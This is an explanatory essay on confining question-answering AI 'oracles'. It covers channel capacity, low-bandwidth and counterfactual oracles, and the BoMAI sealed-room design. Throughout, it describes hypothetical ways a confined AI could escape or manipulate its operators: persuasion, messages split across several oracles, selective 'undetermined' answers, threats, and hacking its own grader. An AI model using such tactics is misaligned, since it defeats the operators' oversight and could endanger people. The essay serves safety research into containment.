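# Natural language or numbers: how a confined AI should communicate with its operators

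## What an oracle is and how much an answer can carry

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. It cannot move a robot arm or send an email, for example. Restricting an AI this way is a form of confinement, or boxing, which means keeping an AI from affecting the outside world except through channels its operators chose. Operators are the people who ask the AI questions and read or act on its answers.

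Developers usually confine an AI because they do not yet know what it would do with more freedom. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a program that learns to play Super Mario Brothers with a high score as its only objective. Human players have already found bugs that let them run arbitrary code inside the game and set the score to the largest number the game can store. A sufficiently capable program could, without malice, find the same bugs, then look for others in the computer that hosts the game, and from there reach the internet. Developers would like to catch this in testing, but a test is safe only if the system cannot do damage while it runs, and whether it can is what they are trying to find out.

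A container shuts off the direct routes to the world and leaves an indirect one, the operator. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns this into a model. A fraction ε of a person's behaviour follows the AI's advice, and the rest is what the person would have done anyway. The fraction changes from one round of advice to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

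Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05 in every round, ε climbs towards η/(η + δ), or two thirds, even if it starts at zero. Oberman gives the example of a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions, finds them usually right, stops checking, and a year later could not reconstruct the route alone. Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and it leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, so it can't be used to estimate how reliant a real user is. But it does explain why being free to ignore any single answer gives a user only weak protection over a thousand answers.

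Advice can also change the world even if trust in the AI doesn't grow, because a forecast may alter what it forecasts. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI that advises the defender in a conflict. If the advice lets the defender sabotage the attacker first, the two have swapped roles, and it is no longer clear which of them the AI should help.

None of this has to be manipulation, which is influence that serves the AI's aims and that people would reject if they saw how it worked. A rain forecast that leads people to carry umbrellas influences them without manipulating them. An oracle with no influence would be useless, so a restricted channel has to block manipulation but let advice through. Conversation is the most obvious means of manipulation. Babcock and colleagues recall that Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing the part of an AI, once persuaded a human gatekeeper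 to release it. They conclude that people should not let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence.

### From leaky programs to oracles

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this problem for ordinary programs. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to keep the program from passing the data to its owner. Blocking leaks through files and messages is relatively easy, but the program could also encode data in its bill, which the owner has to see. A strict format for bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The program could also open and close files in a pattern, which another program could read one bit at a time by testing whether a file is locked. Or it could vary its load on the machine, and an accomplice could read the message from how slowly other programs ran.

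Lampson sorted these leaks into three types of channel. Storage channels include files that others can read later, legitimate channels include the bill, and covert channels, such as the load on the system, were never intended to carry information. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into the channel, for instance by working out the bill in advance from published prices. Enforcing this on covert channels can require a lot of resources, so a customer willing to accept some leakage could settle for limiting how much information they carry.

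In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy applies the scheme to AI. The legitimate channel becomes something like a text terminal, and a covert one might be a cooling fan that the AI speeds up and slows down in Morse code. The analogy is useful, but Lampson exempted a program's reply to its caller because he wanted to stop the program from informing anyone else. With an oracle, that reply is the danger. Masking doesn't help, because an operator who could determine the answer in advance would have no reason to ask. That leaves Lampson's less demanding alternative, a limit on capacity, which now has to apply to the legitimate channel.

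Lampson also mentioned that a program can injure its customer by not performing as advertised. He saw no general technical cure short of certifying the program, but took some comfort that wrong outputs leave the customer with evidence. An operator has no such evidence when nobody can check the oracle's answer.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed confining machines more intelligent than people, an idea he called the "leakproof singularity". (The singularity is the supposed point at which machines design ever more intelligent machines.) Ideally, such machines would run inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out. Chalmers judged this impossible, or at least pointless, because a machine is useful only if it affects people, and even observing it lets information out. He also wanted to stop information from leaking in, since a machine that understood human psychology,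 even if only from human texts, could work out what behaviour would get an observer to release it. Current language models are trained on large amounts of human text, so they already fail that condition. Chalmers still thought confinement worthwhile in the early stages, because it would give people more time to observe the machines.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) described an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and much later work starts from this description. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom noted that an oracle that takes only yes/no questions could reply with a single bit, or with a few more if it also gave its degree of confidence.

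### How many bits an answer holds

A bit is the information in one choice between two options, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. This gives a common scale for output channels. (An output channel is the route by which the AI's answers reach a reader, together with the set of answers it allows.)

| Permitted output | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
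| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | about 1.6 |
| One item from a list of sixteen | 16 | 4 |
| A probability to three figures | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Twenty yes/no answers in a row | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| A 300-word answer in ordinary English | roughly 2 to the power 1,800 | very roughly 1,800 |

Forms with several fields, tables and formal proofs fall somewhere between the probability and the essay, or beyond the essay, depending on their length.

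The estimate for English rests on an experiment in Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, in which a person guessed a text letter by letter. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. But English is far more predictable. When the guesser could see the 100 preceding letters, the first guess at the next one was right 80 times in 100. From results of this kind, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter. Words average 4.5 letters, so with spaces, punctuation and the longer words of technical prose, 300 words come to about 1,800 characters.

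Language models are trained on essentially the same guessing game, and they give similar figures. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a model over 925 short stories and measured about 3.7 bits per token, a token being a word or piece of a word. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. But Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the bits per character keep falling as the model is given more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off on general web text. So 1,800 bits for 1,800 characters is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also counts only texts that look like normal English. A channel that let through any string of 1,800 letters and spaces could carry about 8,600 bits, though most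 of those strings would be gibberish and an operator would notice.

An AI that answers twenty yes/no questions chooses one of more than a million possible sequences, and 180 probabilities carry as much information as the 300-word essay. An operator who asks a narrow oracle thousands of questions therefore receives a lot of information over time, so a limit on capacity has to cover all the answers together.

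The count must also include everything else the AI can vary. If the AI can choose to stay silent, a yes/no channel has three options. Timing can add even more. If the AI may reply yes or no in any second of a given minute, it has 120 combinations of answer and moment, or about 6.9 bits, of which 5.9 come from the timing. In *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of lecture slides on Lampson's paper, Shmatikov describes such channels as transmitting by when something happens rather than what happens. Operators can close both gaps by releasing every answer at a fixed time and treating silence as a "no".

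The number of bits in an answer, even when counted correctly, doesn't measure the stakes. A "yes" to the question "Is this drug safe?" is one bit whether ten people or ten million go on to take the drug.

### Format, amount and incentive

The format of an oracle's answer, the amount of information in it, and what the AI gains from giving it can vary independently, so a safeguard that addresses one may leave the others unchanged. People who argue about oracles often conflate the three.

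An answer's format doesn't determine how much information it carries. A thousand-digit number carries about 3,300 bits, nearly twice as much as the 300-word essay. If operators wrote 1,024 sentences in advance and let the AI pick one, the reader would see fluent English, but the AI would have contributed only ten bits, about the same as a probability to three figures. A rule that an AI may output only numbers therefore achieves little unless it also limits their length, while a flat ban on words would rule out some very narrow channels. A fixed format may also serve purposes other than safety. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference, reports that the company sells a service called the Decisions API, in which a model picks from preset options in a fraction of a second.

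How much an answer can carry does bear on the AI's power in Oberman's model. In that model, relying more on the AI never reduces what it can bring about, but the proof assumes that the AI can use the channel to recommend anything the person could do. Free text meets that assumption, but a channel with two possible answers often won't. The proof then no longer guarantees that more reliance never reduces the AI's power, which is one theoretical reason to think a narrower channel could help.

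Oberman considers an AI whose reward is the person's approval in each round. Building up the person's reliance benefits such an AI only if the relationship lasts long enough for later gains to outweigh what it gives up early on. In one worked example, the AI's best policy never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Inspecting the output channel alone would not reveal this difference. Lampson insisted that a confined program keep no memory between calls, so that it could not store data for its owner. Oberman finds that resetting memory often enough also removes the incentive to cultivate reliance, though it does not undo whatever the AI has already steered.

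As of December 2026, the most used AI systems talk freely with more than a billion people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Number-only output is a proposal for special settings, such as work with a powerful system whose developers do not trust its aims.

For those settings, researchers have defended five positions. The most restrictive is the low-bandwidth oracle, an AI that can only pick from a short list of answers that people have judged safe in advance. A second position leaves the format open but arranges the AI's reward so that it gains nothing from what readers do with its answer. A third has the AI attach probabilities to sentences, so that its judgement is a number but the question keeps its meaning in plain language. A fourth, formal checking, calls for proofs and fixed fields that a program can verify before any person relies on them. The fifth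 favours natural language, and its defenders hold that people need to read and question an AI's reasons because they have little chance of catching a mistake in an unexplained answer.

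## The case for a short list of permitted answers

Supporters of very narrow output want to deny an AI any chance to argue with its operators. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested limiting an oracle's output until it can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong argued that the main danger is social engineering, which means persuading or tricking people into doing something. He cited Yudkowsky's role-plays as a confined AI, in which Yudkowsky won three games out of five, although the gatekeepers would have earned ten dollars by refusing to let him out. A player limited to those three answers could hardly have bargained.

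Throttling slows such an attack but doesn't rule it out. At about 1.6 bits per answer, an oracle would need more than 1,100 answers to transmit a 300-word plea, and somebody would have to decode them. The risk grows with the number of answers and the number of options for each. Armstrong therefore considers a probability to three figures riskier than a plain "yes", but adds that it may save some follow-up questions. One such probability and a series of yes/no answers transmit about the same amount of information, because narrowing a probability to one part in a thousand takes ten yes/no questions.

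Armstrong also warned that an oracle could still push human development in a particular direction through the content of its answers. It wouldn't need to hide a message in them. Suppose researchers ask about dozens of proposals, and the oracle answers "undetermined" whenever a proposal would help people inspect AIs. The researchers would probably put their effort elsewhere. Each answer would look like honest ignorance, and nobody could show that the oracle knew better, which makes "undetermined" the hardest of the three answers to prove wrong.

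Operators could look for false answers by testing a random sample. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then exhaustively testing perhaps a thousand of the answers. The operators should choose which answers to test after the oracle has given them, so that it can't behave well only on the tests. If all thousand are right, they can be 95% confident that the oracle gets fewer than about 3 in 1,000 wrong. This is good evidence against routine lying but weak evidence against a single well-placed lie, because a random test of a thousand answers has only a 0.1% chance of including one false answer among a million.

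Another of Armstrong's checks is to put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, since a lie would work only if they all told the same one. Narrow output weakens this check. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree. With a list of 1,000 answers, two oracles that each pick a wrong one at random will agree only one time in 999.

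### Safe questions

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, built a protocol around a similar restriction on questions. He calls a question safe if a person could answer it without the AI's help. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first.

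Suppose that exactly one of the cures works. If the AI picks it with probability p, the average wait in years is

3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p

A scientist who tossed a coin would wait four and a half years on average. A perfect oracle cuts that to three years, and an oracle that always names the wrong cure raises it to six. At worst, then, the oracle delays the cure by as much as an unlucky coin toss would. Yampolskiy compared the AI to a very lucky guesser on a multiple-choice test. The answer also fits into one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. A panel of experts could review each question before anyone asks it. Yampolskiy believed the protocol would prevent leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it.

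*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes a further precaution. Operators ask only a small number of yes/no questions, and a secure process shuffles the answers before releasing them. Shuffling destroys any message that depends on the order in which answers arrive. But an answer is useless unless the operator knows which question it belongs to, so shuffling cannot remove the information in the answers themselves.

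The example of the two cures works because a coin toss would have been acceptable, but a coin toss can be unacceptable for reasons the scientist doesn't see. Suppose both cures work, but one causes infertility twenty years later, which no three-year trial would reveal. A coin would pick that cure half the time, while an oracle whose objective favored infertility would pick it every time. The problem grows with the number of questions. Over twenty such choices, chance would produce the single worst combination about one time in a million, and an oracle could produce it on purpose. A panel that reviews questions one at a time would have no reason to object to any of them.

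Safe questions are also hard to construct. People have to know enough about a problem to narrow it down to a few options, and to find the answer themselves if necessary, but not enough to prefer one option. The two cures meet these conditions by stipulation. If the scientist already thought one cure was 80% likely to be right, starting with it would give an average wait of 3.6 years, and even a perfect oracle would save only about seven months. And if the oracle named the other cure, the scientist would have to decide whether to trust it over the evidence, which is the sort of trust the protocol was supposed to make unnecessary.

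Operators will also be tempted to relax the rules. After a hundred good answers, the scientist will want to know why the cure works, or want the oracle to propose a third candidate. Each step is small and has an obvious benefit. The AI doesn't need to argue for any of them, because its record of useful answers is enough to persuade the operators. Yampolskiy thinks secure confinement is unlikely to last, and offers the protocol as a way to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. The protocol can achieve that aim even if operators would eventually loosen it.

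### The low-bandwidth oracle

A more formal version of the idea comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They deliberately assume the worst: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape, and at least one possible answer would get it out. After hearing a question, it picks one output from the set

{o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}

Each of the outputs o₁ to oₙ ends the episode with some ordinary reward. The output e eventually leads to the oracle's release, after which the oracle collects the highest possible reward. The model is the same whether e is a moving plea or a blueprint with a hidden flaw. An oracle that maximises its reward will always choose e.

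The low-bandwidth oracle removes that option. Operators draw up a list L = {l₁, l₂, …, lₘ} that doesn't contain e, and the oracle has to choose from the list. It would still prefer e. The other design, the counterfactual oracle, addresses that motive instead. In the most extreme case of the low-bandwidth design, L contains only "yes" and "no".

Safety then depends on keeping e off the list. If L is short, people can read every entry. For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length K of the shortest dangerous message and allowing any message shorter than K. This lets the oracle say more, but the operators must rely on a guess about human psychology instead of checking each message. If K is 20 bits, the oracle could send about a million different messages, and nobody would have read them all beforehand.

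The shortest dangerous message also depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless as a reply to "Will it rain tomorrow?" but could be disastrous as a reply to "Is it safe to connect you to the internet?". In the second case e is a single bit long, and even the shortest list contains it. Operators therefore have to approve each list together with its question and what they plan to do about each answer, rather than approve "yes" and "no" once for all questions.

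The question itself doesn't have to be in words. In this design the list supplies one part of it and the reward supplies the other. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a list of companies on a stock exchange, where the operators want to know which company's shares will do best over the next week. They can give the oracle the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the company that the oracle picked, with 1 for the best performer. On a list of sixteen, picking the best company earns 1, picking the second best earns 14/15 and picking the worst earns 0. If the operators kept the list but rewarded the oracle according to how many people each company hired, they would be asking a different question. (Because operators see the answer before the week is over, it may also help to make itself true.)

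Since the reward can depend on human judgement, the operators can ask about things they could not define in advance. Suppose they want to know which of several research projects to fund. They can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice to have turned out. Without the random project, they would have nothing to compare the oracle's choice with. A sufficiently capable oracle could work out what the operators value without being told.

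In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles. The announcement, *Contest*, applies this method to a list of one million AI safety projects. Choosing one project conveys only about 20 bits, but the list is far too long for operators to vet every entry. The term "low-bandwidth" is therefore little assurance of safety without a number attached. But people wrote all the proposals, so the oracle can't add anything of its own.

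An oracle can steer people even when they have read every answer on the list. A comment under *Contest* gives an example in which operators ask which of several courses of action to take while a hostile AI is about to appear, and one of the options would stop it. If the hostile AI would later seize control and give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle does best by recommending a different option. Every option may look reasonable, and the harm comes from people not taking the one that would have stopped the hostile AI. The comment calls this a milder version of a problem with oracles that can send long messages. It is milder because the oracle can't invent a plan of its own. Operators could reduce the problem further by scoring the answer soon, before much else can happen.

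### Why the reward must end with the question

The list limits what one answer can do. Armstrong and O'Rourke also need an episodic reward to limit what a series of answers can do. This reward depends on only one question, so later events cannot add to it.

Suppose, for example, that an oracle earns 1 point for an honest answer and 100 for escaping, and that the message it needs to send to escape is too long for one answer but fits into two. If its points add up across both questions, honesty earns it 2 points and sending the two halves of the message earns it 100. If each question is a separate episode, the oracle's score for the first question is final before anyone asks the second, so it would lose a point by sending the first half of the message and gain nothing. Oberman's result about reliance is similar, in that the AI gives something up to build a person's trust only if the relationship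 lasts long enough to make up for it.

The safety of the low-bandwidth oracle therefore depends on the AI's aims as well as on restricting its output. The list of permitted answers limits any single answer regardless of what the AI wants. Safety over many answers also requires the AI to care only about the current question, and developers can't be certain that training with an episodic reward will produce an AI that does. Someone who doubts that AIs can have such narrow aims should trust the design for only a handful of questions.

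### Combining answers from several oracles

Using a fresh oracle for each question doesn't avoid the problem by itself, as Armstrong and O'Rourke show. In their example, the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the other 5, so they still receive a 10-bit message.

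Each oracle chooses from 32 possible outputs, and people can read all 64. But the two outputs together form one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, which nobody has inspected. In the paper's notation, L × L may contain unsafe messages even if L contains only safe answers. If 1011000111 is the message that leads to release, the first oracle can send 10110 and the second 00111. Both benefit from the escape as long as they are still waiting for their reward when people read the whole message. They may not need to communicate, because two sufficiently capable systems could each work out what the other would send.

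The remedy is for the operators to run the first oracle, check its 5 bits, reward it and terminate it before they run the second. A false first half now loses the reward, and a later escape comes too late to make up for the loss. The first oracle therefore does best by giving the true first half.

Checking also helps because, once the operators know the first 5 bits, only 32 of the 1,024 complete messages remain possible. One of those could still be dangerous if the true first half happens to match the start of a dangerous message, but the operators can read all 32 before they run the second oracle.

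This works only if people can check the first half of the answer on its own. Suppose a city's water network has 1,024 sections of pipe and one of them leaks. Engineers can ask the first oracle which of 32 districts contains the leak, confirm the answer by measuring the pressure there, and then ask the second oracle which of the district's 32 sections to dig up. If they wanted the ten-bit code to a safe instead, five correct bits wouldn't open it, so they couldn't tell whether the first oracle was right until they had all ten, and by then they would have read the whole message. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for low-bandwidth oracles can be split into small parts that people can verify one at a time. The rules of *Contest* were stricter and allowed only one oracle per problem unless the entrant could justify using more.

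One entrant, sandfort, proposed a way to get long answers with less checking. Operators would run many short-list oracles in sequence and read most of the answers without scoring them. Occasionally they would hide an answer, score it, and end the sequence. If they hid one answer in 1,000, they could receive 360 answers of 5 bits each, enough for a 300-word text, about 70% of the time. This is convenient, but the list no longer limits much, because the series as a whole can carry as much information as free text. Any remaining safety has to come from the reward, which the oracle can earn only from answers that nobody reads. As sandfort acknowledges, hiding answers in this way makes a low-bandwidth oracle no safer.

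### Can an oracle rebuild any text from yes/no answers?

A common objection to narrow output is that a user can still extract any text through repeated questions. A computer stores text as ones and zeros, so a person can ask "Is the first bit a 1?", then "Is the second bit a 1?", and so on until they have the whole text. A malicious user could use this method to extract a program that would help to take over the world. At the usual eight bits per character, a text of 300 words would take about 14,400 questions. A person asking one question a minute, day and night, would need ten days, but a script could easily automate the process.

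The arithmetic is right, but the oracle can't do this alone, because somebody has to ask the questions, put the bits together and run the program. Operators who want to keep the output narrow can refuse to ask such a series of questions, which should be easy to recognise. The series also breaks Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule about checking. Nobody can verify the first bit of an unknown program on its own, so the operators would have to read the entire text before they could settle any of the rewards.

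In another version of the objection, the oracle answers honestly until people trust it, then works its own instructions into its replies to ordinary questions, without anyone having asked for a text. This is hard to do because the question determines what each answer means. When engineers ask whether bridge A can carry more weight than bridge B, "yes" means that it can. To encode a text in a run of yes/no answers, the oracle would have to give the wrong answer about half the time, since the bit it needs will match the truth only by chance. A random check of ten answers would then expose it 999 times in 1,000. It could instead lie rarely and use the position of each lie to carry the message, but a reader would have to know which answers were lies to decode it, so the oracle would need an accomplice outside.

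Part of the objection still holds when the oracle produces no text. Engineers who ask an oracle to settle twenty design choices let it pick one design out of more than a million, and they build that design without ever receiving a blueprint. Each answer may be defensible, and the flaw may lie in how the choices interact, which is the same problem as with L × L. So the objection holds only when operators ask a long series of questions and act on the combined result.

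Operators should therefore set their limit on bits for each decision, and count every answer that feeds into it, however many oracles or sessions they came from. They can also write down their questions in advance, so that early answers don't influence later questions. This isn't always possible. In the search for the leaking pipe, the second question depends on the first answer, and the engineers have to rely on their pressure gauge.

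### How strict to be with which AI

Few developers would accept these limits for every system, and Babcock and colleagues tie the limits to the AI's capability. They would stop two-way conversation at one level of capability, and at some higher level they think developers should take great care even with log files and performance metrics, the largely numerical records that show what a system is doing. A team that restricts its AI to "yes" and "no" but still reads long logs that the AI can influence has left open a wider channel than the one it closed. An AI could also hide messages in images.

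Babcock and colleagues accept that limiting an AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but they say this would also severely reduce its usefulness and make it much harder to develop and study. The 2017 guidelines classify a small number of yes/no questions as "heavy containment", the term for measures that developers have strong theoretical reason to trust even against a superintelligent AI. Other examples are putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, or running the AI in encrypted form without decrypting it. Babcock and colleagues expect that a team in a competitive race would fall behind if it used such measures. They think responsible teams would probably accept safeguards that keep costs within the same order of magnitude, such as preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.

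If they are right, short lists may be missing where they would matter most, since the teams closest to building a dangerously persuasive system are also likely to be under the most pressure to keep up with competitors. This is an objection to relying on developers to adopt short lists voluntarily. It doesn't count against a team that is willing to accept the competitive disadvantage, or against a rule that requires every team to use them.

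A willing team would still have to decide how long its list can be. The 2017 guidelines leave open how much information an AI can communicate while its operators maintain maximum security, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's K is essentially the same unknown. Until someone can estimate it, operators can vouch for a list only if people can read all of it and every combination of answers the operators intend to act on.

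## The case for removing the AI's motive and leaving the format open

Operators wouldn't need to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message if the AI gained nothing by sending one. Some researchers therefore leave the format of the answer open and change the reward instead. They argue that an oracle has no reason to write a manipulative essay if its reward is the same whether or not the essay persuades anybody, so forcing it to answer in numbers adds little protection.

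The crudest way to remove the motive is to switch the oracle off, without a reward, before anyone reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this makes the oracle safe but useless, because an oracle that receives no reward for any answer has no reason to give a true one. Their counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by receiving a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

### The reward for an unread answer

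Suppose the operators want to know F, a company's profit next year in millions of dollars, and the oracle answers with a number o. A random draw then decides what happens to the answer. Most of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and read the answer afterwards. Perhaps one time in a hundred, nobody reads it. Instead, an automated grader stores the answer, waits for the company to report its profit, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this second case an erasure event, E. The oracle has to answer before it can know whether an erasure will happen.

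Its reward is

R = I_E S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, and S(F, o) is the grader's score. S has to be a proper scoring rule, which is a formula for grading forecasts under which the best expected score comes from stating one's true estimate, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A common choice is the squared error with a minus sign:

S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

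If the oracle's estimate of the average profit is m, its expected score works out as

−(variance of F) − (m − o)²

The oracle can't change the variance, so it maximizes its expected score by setting o equal to m. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 10, a forecast of 7 has an expected score of −9, a forecast of 8 gets −10, and a forecast of 4 gets −18. Many natural scoring rules are not proper. For example, an oracle rewarded only for exact hits would never answer 7, because the profit is never 7.

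Squared error is one member of a large family. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g gives a proper scoring rule

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

and g(o) = o² gives the squared error again, apart from an F² term that the oracle can't influence if nobody reads its forecast.

The reward is zero unless there is an erasure, so the oracle's expected reward is the probability of E times its expected score when E happens. The operators set that probability, and it doesn't affect which answer is best. When E happens nobody reads o, so o can't affect F, and the condition in the definition of a proper scoring rule holds. The best answer is therefore

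o = 𝔼(F | E)

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast.

A message that would persuade the operators to release the oracle earns it nothing under this reward. If the operators read the message, the oracle's reward has already been set to zero. If an erasure occurs, the message reaches only the grader, which compares it with the company's profit and gives it a very poor score.

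Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore place no limit on how much this oracle may output. Operators can ask any number of questions under one erasure event and add up the scores. They can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely and how probable it is. With g(o) = o², an oracle that names an outcome with a 60% chance and reports that probability accurately has an expected score of 0.36, compared with 0.04 for an outcome with a 20% chance.

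Operators are instead limited in which questions they can ask, because the grader must be able to score the answer. An oracle will give a useful answer about whether a treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment whenever there is an erasure. Prose is even harder to grade. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, notes that people can look at the question and produce the correct answer themselves, as long as the oracle's answer can't influence theirs. Operators could then ask for an essay by having an expert write one during each erasure and scoring the oracle on how closely its essay matched. This would reward the oracle for writing what the expert would have written, including any mistakes, so operators who want prose may have to accept roughly human quality.

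### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its task was to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the first company made 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became

0.7 × (unread profit) + 0.6 × (forecast)

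For a company with an unread profit of 6, a forecast of 6 leads to an actual profit of 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8.

The network learned only from erasures, when nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted two error curves during training. The error falls to zero when nobody reads the forecast but stays well above zero when people do, because the network predicts what would have happened if they hadn't read it. Once the network has learned to predict profits for unread forecasts perfectly, each company whose forecast is read makes 30% more than predicted, so the squared error averages about 19 across all 26 companies.

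For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast, a forecast of 10.5 stays true after people read it, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of forecasts people had read would learn to forecast 10.5, which would raise the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, even though that forecast becomes wrong once people read it.

The experiment confirms that training on erasures alone produces the answer in the formula. It doesn't test whether the design stops manipulation, because a network this small couldn't have planned any. Training this way could also require many questions. The horizontal axis counts only erasures, so if one answer in a hundred were erased, every 500 steps along it would take about 50,000 questions.

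### A conversation in a sealed room

The counterfactual oracle rules out conversation, because it can't learn from replies to an answer that nobody reads. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), which can talk freely. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. "Myopic" means that it tries to maximise only the reward from the current episode, which lasts for a fixed number of turns. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining turn is zero.

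BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the door opens. By then BoMAI has received all the reward it will get for that episode, so a plan to gain power outside would bring it no more reward. Babcock and colleagues would forbid two-way conversation with an untrusted AI this capable, but Cohen and colleagues allow it because the most BoMAI could gain by winning over the operator is the reward the operator can enter before leaving.

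But BoMAI has to learn what determines its reward, and it could get this wrong. The operator enters a reward, and the computer stores it in a memory cell. BoMAI might conclude that its reward is the number the operator enters or the number in the cell. Both theories fit the evidence as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. Under the second theory, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside that would later change the number in the cell.

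Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory. BoMAI considers a huge number of possible models of the world, and each model's starting weight is multiplied by β, a factor between 0 and 1, for every cell of memory it uses during an episode. If β is 0.1, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with a ten-billionth of the weight. A model in which outside events can alter the current reward has to simulate the outside world during the episode, while a model in which only the room matters can postpone that until the door opens, when memory use is no longer penalised.

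Their main safety theorem concerns what they call benign models. In a benign model, BoMAI's actions can't change the current episode's reward by way of the outside world. The theorem says that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards BoMAI always plans with a benign model. It rests on two stated assumptions:

- The true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers, and so is the true policy of a human mentor who takes over some episodes to help it explore.
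- Any model that is accurate enough and not benign uses more memory than the true one.

It also requires that nothing leaks from the room during an episode and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build, since it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. The second is plausible but has little evidence. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), looked at ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and found that successful programs tended to use wider networks for tasks with more variables. The trend is loose, since two walking tasks had 24 variables each, but one network was 400 units wide and the other 1,600. These were also separate tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the room. Cohen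 and colleagues present the data only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't establish how many episodes must pass before BoMAI becomes unambitious. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon notice that its reward stops when the door opens, probably long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans involving it.

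The theorem also doesn't guarantee that BoMAI's answers will be right. The operator rewards convincing answers, which may be false. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because operators could find the mistake and try again, for example by using the next episode to ask for the best case against the proposal. That works for a proof or a research plan. It is less reassuring if the operator leaves with a convincing but faulty design for a dam and somebody builds it, because the dam could fail and harm people downstream even though BoMAI had no motive to cause that.

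BoMAI could also threaten the operator with some disaster outside unless it gets full marks. Cohen and colleagues reply that it would need the operator's help to carry out the threat, so the operator could defeat it by going home and doing nothing. This reply works if the operator is calm and understands the set-up. A frightened operator might give BoMAI full marks, which would spoil its answer but wouldn't by itself harm anyone outside.

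The 2021 version adds two designs meant to produce correct answers. In one, two AIs argue opposite sides of a yes/no question in the sealed room, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator reads BoMAI's text and then states a probability for some event. BoMAI does best when that probability would score well under a proper scoring rule, so it has a reason to inform the operator rather than mislead them.

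### Can the oracle reach its own grade?

All these designs assume that the AI can get its reward only by earning it. Alex Turner objected, in a discussion under Dai's post, that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, and that making it very hard to hack is the confinement problem again. An oracle can gain from hacking the grader whenever the outcome is uncertain. If a profit will be either 4 or 10, an oracle that forecasts it honestly has an expected score of −9, while one that could alter the stored forecast afterwards would get 0.

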